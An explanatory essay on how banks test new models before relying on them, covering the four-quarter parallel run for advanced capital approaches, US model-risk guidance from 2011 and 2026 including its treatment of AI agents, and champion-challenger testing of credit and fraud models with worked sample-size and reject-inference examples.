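A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, including retained profits, which absorbs losses before anyone else loses money. Regulators set a minimum ratio of capital to *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Regulators fix the weight for each type of asset in the standard calculation, while banks using the *advanced approaches* estimate the risk with their own models.

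Suppose a bank has $60 billion of capital. Its risk-weighted assets are $600 billion using the standard weights and $480 billion using its own models, so its capital ratio is 10% on the standard calculation and 12.5% on its own. The higher ratio lets the bank lend more with the same capital, which gives it a financial reason to prefer models that produce lower risk estimates.

The two results are also supposed to differ, because the models are meant to measure risk more finely than fixed weights can. On a payslip, a gap of this size would mean that at least one system was wrong, but here it might mean that the bank's loans are safer than average or that its models underestimate risk.

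### Four consecutive quarters

eCFR's *Qualification process*, the online text of the rule for national banks, sets out the steps. The bank's board first approves a plan that compares the bank's current practice with the requirements and lists the remaining work, with dates and a budget. The bank sends this plan to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, at least 60 days before the parallel run begins. The run must last at least four consecutive calendar quarters. Throughout it, the bank reports its ratios to the OCC every quarter, but the standard calculation still determines how much capital it must hold.

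A bank can start the run more easily than it can finish it. The *Interagency Statement* (2008), issued jointly by the OCC and the three other federal banking agencies of the time, made the plan the only explicit condition for starting. The agencies warned banks to wait until they expected to meet all the requirements for four quarters in a row. If a supervisor found a bank falling short, that quarter might not count. A bank whose third quarter didn't count would need four more good ones, so its run would last at least seven quarters.

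The OCC releases a bank from the run when three conditions hold:

- The bank fully complies with the qualification requirements for its models, data and controls.
- It has completed a satisfactory parallel run.
- It has an adequate process for staying compliant afterwards.

None of these conditions sets a tolerance for the gap between the two ratios, which is reasonable because the ratios should differ. Supervisors therefore cannot simply check whether the figures match and have to judge how the bank produces them. The agencies also stressed that their own reviews did not count as validation, the testing a bank had to do itself to see whether its models perform as intended.

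A year is long enough to test whether staff can collect the data, run the models and file the reports, since they have to do it four times, including once at the end of the financial year. It is too short to test the models' estimates, because banks hold capital against severe losses that may come once a decade or less often. A bank could complete four calm quarters without any evidence of how its models would perform in a recession.

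### A one-year run that took several

In July 2007 the agencies expected banks to carry out their parallel runs in 2008 (Federal Reserve, 2007). The rule took effect on 1 April 2008. Banks covered from the outset had to plan to leave the parallel run by 1 April 2011, so they had to start its four quarters by about April 2010. The first releases from the parallel run came almost four years after April 2010. *Agencies permit certain banking organizations to begin using advanced approaches framework* (Federal Reserve, 2014) names eight banking groups, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs. The Federal Reserve (2015) released Wells Fargo a year later, and Bank of America followed in September 2015.

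| Banking group | Release announced | New ratios used from | Quarters since April 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight groups | 21 February 2014 | Second quarter of 2014 | 16 |
| Wells Fargo | 31 March 2015 | Second quarter of 2015 | 20 |
| Bank of America | 3 September 2015 | Fourth quarter of 2015 | 22 |

The last column is an estimate because the announcements give no start dates and supervisors could extend a bank's deadline. Some groups may have started later, and others could have started as early as 2008. Even so, the runs probably lasted about four to five times the minimum.

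The agencies did not explain the delay when they announced the releases. They had rewritten the capital rules in July 2013, while the runs were under way, so the banks were preparing for requirements that changed. Because the reports banks filed during the runs were confidential, outsiders cannot tell how much of the time was spent on faulty models, poor data or the regulators' own reviews.

One result of the parallel runs did become public. In 2015 the OCC and the other agencies corrected technical and typographical errors in the rule itself, and clarified some requirements, because of what they saw when reviewing the runs. Similarly, a payroll team may not discover that a pay agreement is ambiguous until two systems apply it differently.

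### The older calculation stays in force

The agencies originally meant to phase in the new calculation. After the parallel run, a bank would pass through three periods of at least a year each, with risk-weighted assets subject to a floor of 95% of the older figure in the first period, 90% in the second and 85% in the third. The bank needed its supervisor's approval for each step. The agencies also had to publish a study of the new approach, and in general no bank could leave the last period until the agencies had dealt with any serious deficiency the study found.

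The table applies these floors to the bank with $60 billion of capital.

| Stage | Risk-weighted assets that count | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel run | $600 billion | 10.0% |
| First floor, 95% | $570 billion | 10.5% |
| Second floor, 90% | $540 billion | 11.1% |
| Third floor, 85% | $510 billion | 11.8% |
| Own models alone | $480 billion | 12.5% |
| Rule that applied from 2014 | $600 billion | 10.0% |

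In practice, as the last row shows, by the time the first banks finished their parallel runs, the 2013 rules required them to meet the minimum ratios under both calculations. A summary of those rules published by Mondaq adds that banks must also use the lower ratio for the capital buffer, an extra layer above the minimum. *Capital Recalibration*, a briefing by the law firm Moore & Van Allen, confirms that the largest banks still calculate both ways and use the more binding result.

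A bank's models can increase the capital it needs, but they can't reduce it below the standard requirement. If this bank's models put its risk-weighted assets at $700 billion, its ratio would be 8.6% and that figure would count. The arrangement protects against models that understate risk, even if a supervisor has misjudged them. It also removes the bank's main incentive to build the models and requires it to maintain two calculations indefinitely. It works because both results are on the same scale, so it is always clear which one is more cautious.

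This regime may soon end. On 19 March 2026 the agencies proposed a single "expanded risk-based approach" with standard methods for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Agencies Capital Proposals Seek to Reduce Regulatory Burden* (2026) explains that the proposal would eliminate the advanced approaches. The four-quarter run would end too, since its purpose is to admit banks to those approaches. Perera's *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (2026) reports that the rules were still pending in mid-November 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has told a House committee that she expects to finish them soon, according to Capital's *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*, a Turkish news report.

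### The 2011 guidance on other models

Banks also use models to approve loans, price products and manage their own risks. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on all these uses, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. In *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco told banks of every size to apply it in proportion to their complexity and reliance on models.

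Most of the guidance concerns validation. The agencies wanted this work done, or at least critically reviewed, by people who had neither built the model nor depended on it, and who had enough authority to get it changed. They called this kind of review "effective challenge", which does not involve a challenger model despite the similar name.

Validators begin with the model's design, assumptions and data. If a bank built a lending model on homeowners' records, for instance, validators should question its use for tenants. After launch, the bank monitors whether the model still works as customers and markets change. The agencies expected a review at least once a year.

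Monitoring includes *benchmarking*, in which the bank compares the model's results with those of another model or outside data. A lender might compare its default estimates with those from a credit bureau. A large difference should lead the bank to investigate, but it doesn't prove the bank's model wrong, because the benchmark is only another estimate. The agencies also cautioned that a close match could give a bank false comfort. Two models built on the same years of low defaults would produce similar estimates, and both could be too optimistic.

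The guidance also covers *overrides*, where staff ignore or reverse what the model recommends. Banks should record the reasons and track how these decisions turn out. If staff often override the model, or regularly do better than it, the model probably needs rebuilding. Tracking overrides also gives the bank a running comparison between the model and experienced employees, but only for cases where staff disagreed strongly enough to act.

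*Outcomes analysis* compares the model's forecasts with what later happened. Its best-known form, back-testing, covers a period not used to build the model. That can mean waiting a year for results from a loan model with a 12-month outcome window. For models with long windows, the agencies recommended early-warning measures such as the share of borrowers who miss a payment in the first few months. They did not accept these measures, or tests on records held out during development, as a replacement for back-testing.

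When a bank adjusted a model, the agencies called for "parallel outcomes analysis", which tests the original and adjusted versions against the same real outcomes. If the original predicts that 80 of 2,000 borrowers will default within a year, the adjusted version predicts 110, and 106 do, the adjusted version is more accurate. If the adjusted version did no better than the original, the agencies expected more changes before it replaced the original.

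Comparing a model with its adjusted version is the closest the 2011 guidance comes to champion-challenger testing, which it did not make mandatory. The adjusted version serves as a shadow challenger, and no customer is assigned to it at random. In lending, the outcomes for rejected applicants are still missing, because the bank approved all 2,000 borrowers using the original model.

### What the 2026 guidance changed

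On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter document, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All supervised banks, in proportion to size and use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
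| Validation before first use | Expected, with tight limits on models that have serious faults | Usual, but an urgent business need may justify using the model first, with controls |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its importance |
| Comparison with other models | Benchmarking described in detail | One brief mention, as a possible check on a model's design |
| Original and adjusted model compared on real outcomes | Called an important test | Absent |

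The agencies kept the basic structure and the principle of "effective challenge". Banks should still examine a model's design, compare its results with real outcomes and monitor it after launch. They should consider correcting or rebuilding a model that misses the bank's own performance thresholds. The new text doesn't mention challenger models, but it doesn't discourage banks from using them.

The omission of parallel outcomes analysis matters because a new model can meet a bank's threshold and still be worse than the model it replaces. Suppose the bank accepts default forecasts within one percentage point of the actual rate. A new model that is out by 0.8 points passes, even if the old one was out by only 0.3. The bank will discover that the new model is worse only if it keeps running the old one on the same loans.

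The agencies also stated that the guidance is not enforceable and that supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it. Under a footnote in the Federal Reserve text, however, supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. An examiner could therefore object to the harm that an untested model causes, but not to the lack of testing alone.

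### Generative and agentic AI

The same document excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving", but it still covers other AI models. Banks must rely on their own risk management to decide what controls the excluded systems need.

The exclusion could mean that the guidance covers only part of a process. An agent might read a loan applicant's payslips, pass the income to a credit-scoring model and write to the applicant with the result. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. If the agent mistakes a yearly bonus for monthly pay, the scoring model will give the wrong answer even though it is working as designed.

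Commentators differ on how large a gap this leaves. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says that bankers must sort out many concerns about agentic AI themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks must still address the risks, and *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have some suitable tools. These positions are compatible, because a bank can have a duty to manage a risk, and a supervisor can have the power to examine it, without either knowing how much testing is enough.

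In April the agencies promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. They do not appear to have published it by the end of November 2026. The FDIC has issued a separate request about its examinations of banks' IT. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC asks how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption of new technology from properly controlled experiments, a question relevant to trials of AI agents.

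The OCC went further on its own when it published Bulletin 2026-54 on 4 November 2026, a framework for examiners that refers to AI as "Super Intelligence". National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* describes 16 components, including limits on what an AI system may do, human approval for important decisions, and records detailed enough to reconstruct its actions. Banks should also consider how they would suspend a system or reverse a harmful action, which is a form of fallback. The OCC (2026) lists credit decisions, payments and fraud detection among the uses that examiners may look at.

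The OCC's framework sorts uses into four illustrative levels of risk. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the level depends on what the system can do and how easily someone can undo its actions, as well as on how sophisticated it is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Higher-risk uses may call for more rigorous testing, but the OCC does not assign fixed controls to any level.

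The OCC's supervisory framework creates no new requirements, so the OCC has not made a parallel run compulsory for even the riskiest agents. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the wording is mostly permissive and that the OCC expects to revise it as the technology changes. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

### Evidence and paperwork

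The capital rule is the best argument for firm requirements. Under it, a bank cannot shorten the parallel run to meet a launch date or declare its own test a success. Queensland's payroll board did both when it ended user testing with defects outstanding. The rule also ensures that the regulator has a dated report, for every quarter of the run, of what the new models produced while the old calculation was in force. Without the requirement, a bank under pressure to save money would have good reason to stop after one or two quarters.

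In autumn 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, made a similar argument about AI when she urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports her warning that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed as AI-related risks grow. She was concerned mainly with security, but the point also applies to testing, because a supervisor who can't criticise a bank for not running a test has little chance of seeing the results.

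The same parallel runs also provide an argument against firm rules. Banks had to write detailed plans, prove compliance with a long list of requirements and file confidential reports for years. Even then, the older calculation limited how far their models could reduce the capital they needed. The public record shows that the banks satisfied their supervisors, but not how large the differences between the two calculations were, what caused them or whether the models predicted losses better than fixed weights. A bank can meet every procedural requirement with a model that later fails, particularly if no recession occurs during the run.

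A fixed period also suits some systems better than others. Four quarters fits a calculation that banks report every quarter. But if an agent's supplier replaces the underlying language model after five months, a 12-month run would produce evidence about a system that no longer exists, unless the bank restarted the count. This risk supports the agencies' reluctance to prescribe a method while the technology is changing so quickly.

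It is a weaker reason for leaving out the other parts of the capital rule. Whichever language model the agent uses, regulators could require a bank to write down its conditions for release before the trial starts, record the agent's results alongside the staff's, and have someone outside the project decide when the trial ends. This would add some paperwork, but examiners could use it to find out what the bank knew when it let the agent act.

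## Testing a new credit model on live applicants

Neither SR 11-7 nor SR 26-2 requires a lender to try a new credit model on real applicants before adopting it. Lenders began doing so in the 1980s because choosing borrowers slightly better is worth a great deal across hundreds of thousands of loans. The test can take two years, and the lender spends at least half of that time waiting to see who repays.

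### From TRIAD to a standard procedure

FICO launched TRIAD, its software for managing credit accounts, in the mid-1980s. FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management* classes it as an "adaptive control" system, which lets a lender keep testing changes to its decisions and adopt those that work. A FICO executive told CU Times' *Navy Federal Depends on TRIAD to Help Automate Human Decisions* (2007) that TRIAD had about 300 users and covered about 65% of the world's credit card accounts. Navy Federal, a member-owned lender, used it to set credit limits and decide whether to reissue cards.

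A lender chooses a cut-off score as well as a model, and refuses applicants who score below it. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) leaves each bank to set its own cut-off according to how much risk it wants to take. A challenger might keep the champion's model and lower the cut-off by ten points. FICO's version of the method changes one thing at a time. If a challenger combines a new model with a lower cut-off and its borrowers default more often, the lender can't tell which change caused the extra defaults.

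The table gives the usual order of work. The times come from *Selling a Credit Score*, an online textbook chapter about lenders that buy scores from outside suppliers. The chapter cites no evidence for them, so they are best read as one practitioner's rules of thumb.

| Step | Usual time | What the lender learns |
|---|---|---|
| Score past applicants | 6 to 12 weeks | Whether the challenger ranks past borrowers better |
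| Run the challenger in shadow | 30 to 90 days | Whether it works on live data, and whom it would decide differently |
| Send it a random share of applicants | Until the group is large enough | How many people it approves, and on what terms |
| Wait for the outcome window | 12 months for unsecured consumer loans, 36 for small businesses | Who defaulted |
| Promote or drop it | One decision | Whether the gain lasts, if the lender keeps a test group |

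### Scoring past applicants

The lender starts with past applications for which it knows how the loans turned out. With a 12-month outcome window, the newest usable application is about 18 months old, because late reports and data cleaning take another six months. *Selling a Credit Score* recommends at least 50,000 applications and 2,500 defaults.

Each record must contain only what the lender knew when it made the decision. Suppose a borrower lost her job in March, a clerk cleared her "current employer" field in April, and she defaulted in June. A model given the empty field will seem to have predicted the default, but the field was filled in when she applied. An outside supplier might tune its scores to the known outcomes, so the lender sends the applications without the outcomes and adds them itself after the scores come back.

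The lender should set its conditions for success before it sees any scores. One common condition uses the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A typical threshold in the textbook chapter is a gain of at least 0.02 over the champion. The lender must also apply the same rules to both models. If it refuses every applicant with a recent bankruptcy whatever the champion's score, it must also refuse those applicants when the challenger approves them.

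### The shadow period and the swap set

Next, the lender runs the challenger in shadow on live applications for a few weeks. This will reveal missing data, slow replies and applicants who differ from those in the old file, and it gives the lender a current swap set.

Return to the lender with 1,000 applications, where each model approves 600 people and they agree on 550. The default rates below are invented.

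| Group | Applicants | Default rate after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 550 | 2.5% |
| Only the champion approves | 50 | 8.5% |
| Only the challenger approves | 50 | Unknown |
| Both refuse | 350 | Unknown |

The champion's 600 borrowers have a default rate of 3.0%. Since the two models share 550 of them, the challenger can do better only if its own 50 default less often than the 50 they replace. When both models approve the same number of people, the relationship is simple:

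change in default rate = share of accounts swapped × (default rate of those swapped in − default rate of those swapped out)

If the challenger's 50 people default at a rate of 4.9%, the overall default rate changes by 1/12 × (4.9% − 8.5%), or −0.3 percentage points, to 2.7%. The lender therefore only needs to know whether the people swapped in will default less than 8.5% of the time.

A lender can check who gains and who loses in the swap set without waiting for outcomes. *Selling a Credit Score* suggests dividing the approval rate of each legally protected group by that of the most favoured group and investigating any ratio below 0.8, a rule of thumb from American employment guidelines. If the challenger approved 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women would be 0.75.

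### Why past loans make a model look better than it is

A lender refuses the applicants its champion rates as riskiest, so its records of past loans show only one of the champion's two kinds of mistake. They include every borrower the champion approved who later defaulted, but none of the applicants it rejected who would have repaid. A challenger that would have approved those applicants therefore gains no advantage when tested on these records.

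Missing outcomes can also mislead a new model. Suppose a lender refuses people who have just changed jobs, unless an experienced underwriter notices large savings in their bank statements. The few job-changers who get loans will repay well. A model trained on the lender's loans, without the savings figure, will treat a recent job change as a good sign and approve job-changers who have no savings.

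The bias sometimes favours the challenger instead. The champion has already rejected the applicants it ranked worst, so its scores distinguish good borrowers from bad ones less well among the people it approved. A challenger can then have a higher AUC on approved loans without being better across all applicants.

Few lenders can measure these effects, because doing so means lending to people they would normally refuse. Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain, did this between 2013 and 2019. It granted 1,967 loans to applicants without scoring them, to see how its whole pool of applicants behaved. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compares these loans with 39,579 that Monedo had approved by score. Among the unscored loans, 66% fell at least three months into arrears, compared with 39% of the scored ones.

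Those two figures give a rough estimate of how many applicants refused by Monedo's scorecard would have repaid. Monedo had historically approved 20–40% of applicants. If it approved 30%, and the mix of applicants was the same in both groups, about 78% of those it refused would have gone bad and 22% would have repaid.

Kozodoi and colleagues then measured how inaccurate a test on approved loans would be. They trained a model on some of the approved loans, used the rest to estimate its performance, and compared that estimate with its actual performance on the 1,967 unscored loans. The estimated AUC was typically off by 0.12, six times the 0.02 gain that might persuade a lender to buy a new score. Some of that error would cancel out when a lender compares two models, but the lender can't know how much. In a simulation with artificial applicants, the test on approved loans predicted that 1.4%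 of future loans would go bad, but 21% did.

### Estimating what refused applicants would have done

Kozodoi and colleagues tested how well *reject inference* can fill in the missing outcomes. They tried nine methods of correcting a model's training data and used the unscored loans to find which produced the best model. The table shows some of these methods, with the share of bad loans each model would have approved if it had accepted the safest 20–40% of applicants.

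| Method | Treatment of refused applicants | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Label all as bad | Assumes that every one would have defaulted | 31.4% |
| Hard cut-off | A model trained on approved loans labels each one good or bad | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | Groups them by score and assigns defaults at a rate set for each group | 24.0% |
| No correction | Leaves them out | 23.9% |
| Reweighting | Leaves them out, but gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble the typical applicant | 23.5% |
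| Bias-aware self-learning | Labels only a selected few for whom the prediction is fairly safe | 22.1% |

Across four measures of quality, five of the nine methods ranked below making no correction. The best method, which Kozodoi and colleagues designed, cut the share of bad loans by 1.8 percentage points. That is a useful gain, but it comes from one lender with an unusually high default rate, where three of the five researchers worked at the time.

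Reject inference is circular because its estimates come from a model that learned from approved borrowers. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the people who differ most from those borrowers. The successful method reduces this problem by discarding the refused applicants who look least like anyone the lender approved. No method can recover information that the lender never recorded, such as the savings the underwriter noticed. An older technique, the Heckman model, tries to account for unrecorded information by estimating the approval decision and the default together. In the simulations, it beat the new method only when staff had overridden the score in more than about a fifth of cases, and it did very badly when overrides were rare.

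Estimated outcomes help more in judging a finished model than in building one. To judge a model, the lender treats each refused applicant's old score as a probability of default and uses it to draw an outcome at random. It then measures the new model on approved and refused applicants together, repeats this many times with fresh draws, and averages the results. On the Monedo data, this reduced the typical error in the predicted share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

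*Fighting sampling bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, estimates that better judging of models could raise the return per dollar lent by up to 5.76 percentage points, and better training by up to 2.07. For this calculation, the preprint took loan sizes and interest rates from American statistics, so the ranking of the two gains is more reliable than the amounts.

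### Approving a few people at random

The direct remedy for missing outcomes is Monedo's approach of lending to a small random sample of applicants regardless of score. The sample includes people whom both the champion and the challenger would refuse, so the lender can use it to test any model, including one built later.

If Monedo had made its 1,967 loans to people who passed its scorecard, 39% would have gone bad instead of 66%, which is about 530 fewer bad loans. The preprint assumes an average loan of $375, interest of about 17% and a loss of half the sum due on each default. On those terms, each extra bad loan costs about $220, so the whole sample costs about $117,000. A bank whose average loan is $10,000 would pay far more for a sample of the same size.

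A lender can reduce the cost by making smaller loans to people in the sample, or by drawing most of the sample from people just below the cut-off, where the champion's predictions are least certain. In the second case, the lender must record each person's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly, as payment firms do with payments they release at random.

Monedo's 66% is accurate to within about two percentage points, which is more than enough to show that 39% was misleading. The sample is far too small, though, to tell apart two models whose default rates differ by a fraction of a point.

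### How many accounts a live split needs

Lenders should randomly assign people rather than applications to the champion or a challenger, so that someone the champion refuses can't reapply and get a challenger. FICO advises giving each challenger less than 10% of cases, which limits the harm if it turns out to be bad.

How long this takes depends on the number of accounts, and the lender can work that out beforehand. Suppose the champion's borrowers default at 3.0%, and the lender wants to detect a challenger whose borrowers default at 2.7%. It has to choose two risks of error. A 5% significance level means that, if the models are equally good, the test will wrongly find a difference one time in 20. A power of 80% means that, if the challenger really is that much better, the test will detect it four times out of five. The standard formula for the number of accounts in the challenger's group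 is:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ k] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the challenger's default rate, p₂ is the champion's, and k is the number of champion accounts for each challenger account. The figures 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. With two equal groups, k is 1:

n = 7.85 × [0.0263 + 0.0291] ÷ 0.000009 ≈ 48,300

Each group therefore needs about 48,300 accounts. If the champion keeps 95% of applicants, k is 19 and the challenger's group needs only about 24,200 accounts, because the champion's much larger group gives an almost exact estimate of its rate.

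But the smaller group takes longer to fill. The assumptions in the next table are that the lender opens 40,000 accounts a month, both models approve the same share of applicants, and the outcome window is 12 months.

| Share sent to the challenger | Accounts needed in its group | Months to fill it | Months until the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24,200 | 12 | 24 |
| 10% | 25,700 | 6 | 18 |
| 20% | 29,300 | 4 | 16 |
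| 50% | 48,300 | 2 | 14 |

At a 5% share, the challenger gets 2,000 accounts a month and its group takes about 12 months to fill. The last borrower to join needs another 12 months to reach the end of the outcome window. Doubling the share to 10% saves six months, but going from 20% to 50% saves only about one, so there is little reason to use an even split. Halving the difference the test must detect roughly quadruples the number of accounts needed.

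After two years, the challenger's group has had about 650 defaults, where the champion would have had about 730. With a difference this small, a lender cannot judge a challenger from its first few hundred loans.

A lender can get a result sooner if both models score every applicant, including those the other model decides. In the example above, both models would accept 11 out of 12 approved borrowers, whose defaults add noise without helping to show which model is better. The lender can instead compare the people swapped in, from the challenger's group, with the people swapped out, from the champion's. It needs only about 310 swapped-in accounts to distinguish a 4.9% default rate from 8.5%, and a 5% share supplies about 167 a month. The group fills in about two months, and the result comes after 14 months instead of 24. Since 310 accounts would contain only about 15 defaults, a cautious lender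 would collect several times as many. The time saved also shrinks if the two swap groups' default rates are closer than in the example.

### Promoting the challenger and keeping a test group

A challenger can achieve a lower default rate by refusing more people, so a lower rate alone is not enough reason to promote it. The lender should compare profit per applicant, or set the two cut-offs so that both models approve the same share of applicants. The lender also needs to decide in advance what to do if the result is unclear, which is likely when the true gain is smaller than the gain the test was planned to detect.

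*Selling a Credit Score* describes a staged rollout, in which the new score is used to decide 10% of applications for 30 days, then 50%, then all of them. These steps are too short to measure defaults. A lender could be using the new score for every applicant long before the first loans reach the end of a 12-month window. The rollout will catch technical failures and sudden jumps in approvals, so it is a sensible way to make the switch after a live split, but a poor substitute for one.

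Once the lender has promoted the challenger, it has good reason to leave perhaps 5% of applicants with the old champion. If defaults rise in both groups, the economy or the applicants have probably changed. If they rise only in the new model's group, the model is the likely cause. Keeping the old model running also lets the lender switch back to it by changing one setting. The lender should also keep approving a few applicants at random, including some the new champion would refuse, because the next challenger will need data on how such people repay.

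### A two-year wait

Two years is a long time to delay adopting a better model. FICO concedes that testing one approach at a time may be unacceptably slow, and proposes running several challengers at once. The lender can then test more models in the same time, but each test still takes two years. Running more challengers also makes it more likely that one will appear better by chance. If four challengers are all exactly as good as the champion, the chance that at least one appears significantly better is about 10%, compared with 2.5% for a single challenger, so the lender needs a stricter test for each.

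How much a lender loses by waiting depends on how sure it already is that the new model is better. With 480,000 new accounts a year, lowering the default rate by 0.3 percentage points prevents 1,440 defaults a year. Keeping 95% of applicants on the old model for two years would therefore mean about 2,700 avoidable defaults. But if the challenger is worse by the same amount, switching at once would cause about as many. A lender with strong evidence from past applicants can reasonably give the challenger 20% of new applicants and finish eight months earlier. A lender with a novel model and little evidence should start at 5%. Early arrears can justify stopping a bad challenger before the window ends, but they are weaker grounds for promoting a good one.

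### Different answers for similar people

When a lender randomly splits live applicants between two models, people with identical records can get different decisions. The usual defence is that nobody yet knows which model is better, so the lender is not knowingly treating either group worse. Identical applicants can also get different decisions if one applies the day before a lender switches models and the other the day after, but nobody learns anything from that difference.

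The defence is weaker for random approvals. Monedo had a scorecard that would have refused many of the people in its sample, and two-thirds of them ended up at least three months behind. Borrowers don't benefit from loans they cannot repay. Lenders that use random approvals should therefore keep the loans small, exclude people who plainly can't afford them, and consider writing off arrears in the sample as a cost of the test. The lender will have no repayment data on the people it excludes, but some gaps in the data are worth accepting.

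### A changing economy

The two groups in a live split borrow at the same time, so a recession affects both and the comparison between them remains fair. The winning model is less certain to still be better for next year's applicants.

Yoshida, Schiozer and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Out-of-Time Credit Scoring Model Risk*, a working paper from Brazil's central bank, tested how well lenders can predict a credit model's performance on later loans. They used loans that 425 institutions made to small businesses, about 200,000 a month. At eight dates between 2014 and 2017, they built one shared model from all the institutions' loans, a specific model for each of the five largest banks, and another for the remaining institutions together. This gave 48 comparisons between a shared model and a specific one, judged by how closely predicted risk matched actual defaults.

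On the loans used to build them, the specific models did better in 46 of the 48 comparisons. Twelve months later they did better in only 26. The table shows how often different kinds of evidence would have pointed to the model that did better a year later.

| Evidence used to choose | Right choices out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Loans used to build the models | 26 |
| Other loans from the same period | 30 |
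| Simulated defaults on the new loans | 34 |

Choosing between the models by coin toss would give 24 correct choices on average. The simulation uses no outcomes from the new loans. For each loan, it averages the two models' default probabilities and uses that average to draw at random whether the loan defaults. It then checks which model fits the drawn defaults better, and repeats the process 1,000 times. This assumes that the true default probability is halfway between the two models' estimates, which may be wrong. The simulation's lead of four correct choices over the simpler check could also be luck. Many of the wrong choices mattered little because the two models were nearly equal. The study covers only loans that banks had granted, so it does not address the missing outcomes of applicants who were refused.

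The Brazilian results suggest that a live split ending in 2026 is good evidence about people who borrowed in 2025 and weaker evidence about those who will borrow in 2027. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, recommend that lenders monitor for two kinds of drift. Data drift is a change in the applicants, such as more of them being self-employed. Concept drift is a change in how often the same kind of applicant defaults. A lender can detect data drift at once from the scores, but to detect concept drift it has to wait for outcomes or keep its test group.

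### Models that update themselves

Some lenders now use models that retrain themselves as new data arrives, so the version that starts a two-year test will be replaced long before the test ends. *In a world of machine learning, is champion / challenger decision testing dead?*, an unsigned blog post on credit risk, argues that testing is still needed because a lender's actions change the outcomes its model predicts. A borrower who has gone over her limit may respond differently to a friendly text message than to a stern letter. A model trained only on responses to letters cannot learn the effect of a text, however often it retrains, so the lender has to try both on comparable groups of people.

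The lender can still run a long test if it treats the whole updating process, including its data, retraining schedule and limits, as the challenger and compares it with a fixed champion. The result will apply to the process rather than to any one version of the model.

Retraining also makes the problem of missing outcomes harder to notice. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that retrained its model after each of 500 batches of applicants, using only the loans it had approved. The model improved as the data accumulated, but the share of bad loans among those it approved was on average six percentage points higher than for a model that learned from every applicant, including those refused.

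## Testing a new fraud model when blocked payments have no outcome

A payment firm that blocks a card payment never learns whether it was fraudulent, just as a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Payment firms can recover these missing outcomes more cheaply, because most payments are smaller than a loan and most fraud comes to light within months. But fraudsters keep trying to get past the model, so its test results go out of date faster than a lender's.

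### How fraud differs from credit

Fraud is much rarer than default. Stripe's *How we built it*, an article by an engineer at the online payments company, reports that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that Stripe's detection system blocks only 0.1% of honest payments. In a million payments, there would be about 1,000 frauds, and the system would block about 1,000 honest payments. Even if it caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be honest.

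A bank usually learns that a payment was fraudulent when the cardholder notices an unfamiliar charge and disputes it. The bank then takes the money back from the shop in a *chargeback*. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the payment company Ant International, measured how long fraud reports took to arrive for payments made in April and May 2026. Of the reports received by late October, 66% came within 30 days of the payment, 86% within 60 days and 98% within 120. Some frauds never appear in such figures because some cardholders rarely check their statements.

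A firm never receives confirmation that a payment was honest. It can only assume so once the payment has gone undisputed for long enough, as *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) points out. If the firm trains a model on last month's payments, it will therefore label many frauds as honest because nobody has disputed them yet.

Investigators can find out sooner whether a payment was fraudulent by phoning the cardholder, but they can check only a limited number of alerts a day. If a bank scores 500,000 payments a day and its investigators can check 100, they see one payment in 5,000, normally one that the champion ranked among the riskiest.

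Fraudsters also respond to each decision. Han and colleagues traced one who tried a new card after a refusal, then changed both card and device after a second. The third attempt succeeded 120 seconds after the first.

### Releasing a few blocked payments at random

A firm can check whether the payments it would block are fraudulent by letting a small random share of them through and waiting to see which ones cardholders dispute. Manapat's 2018 conference talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, explains how Stripe adapted this method from research on online advertising, where people can click only on the adverts a model chooses to show them.

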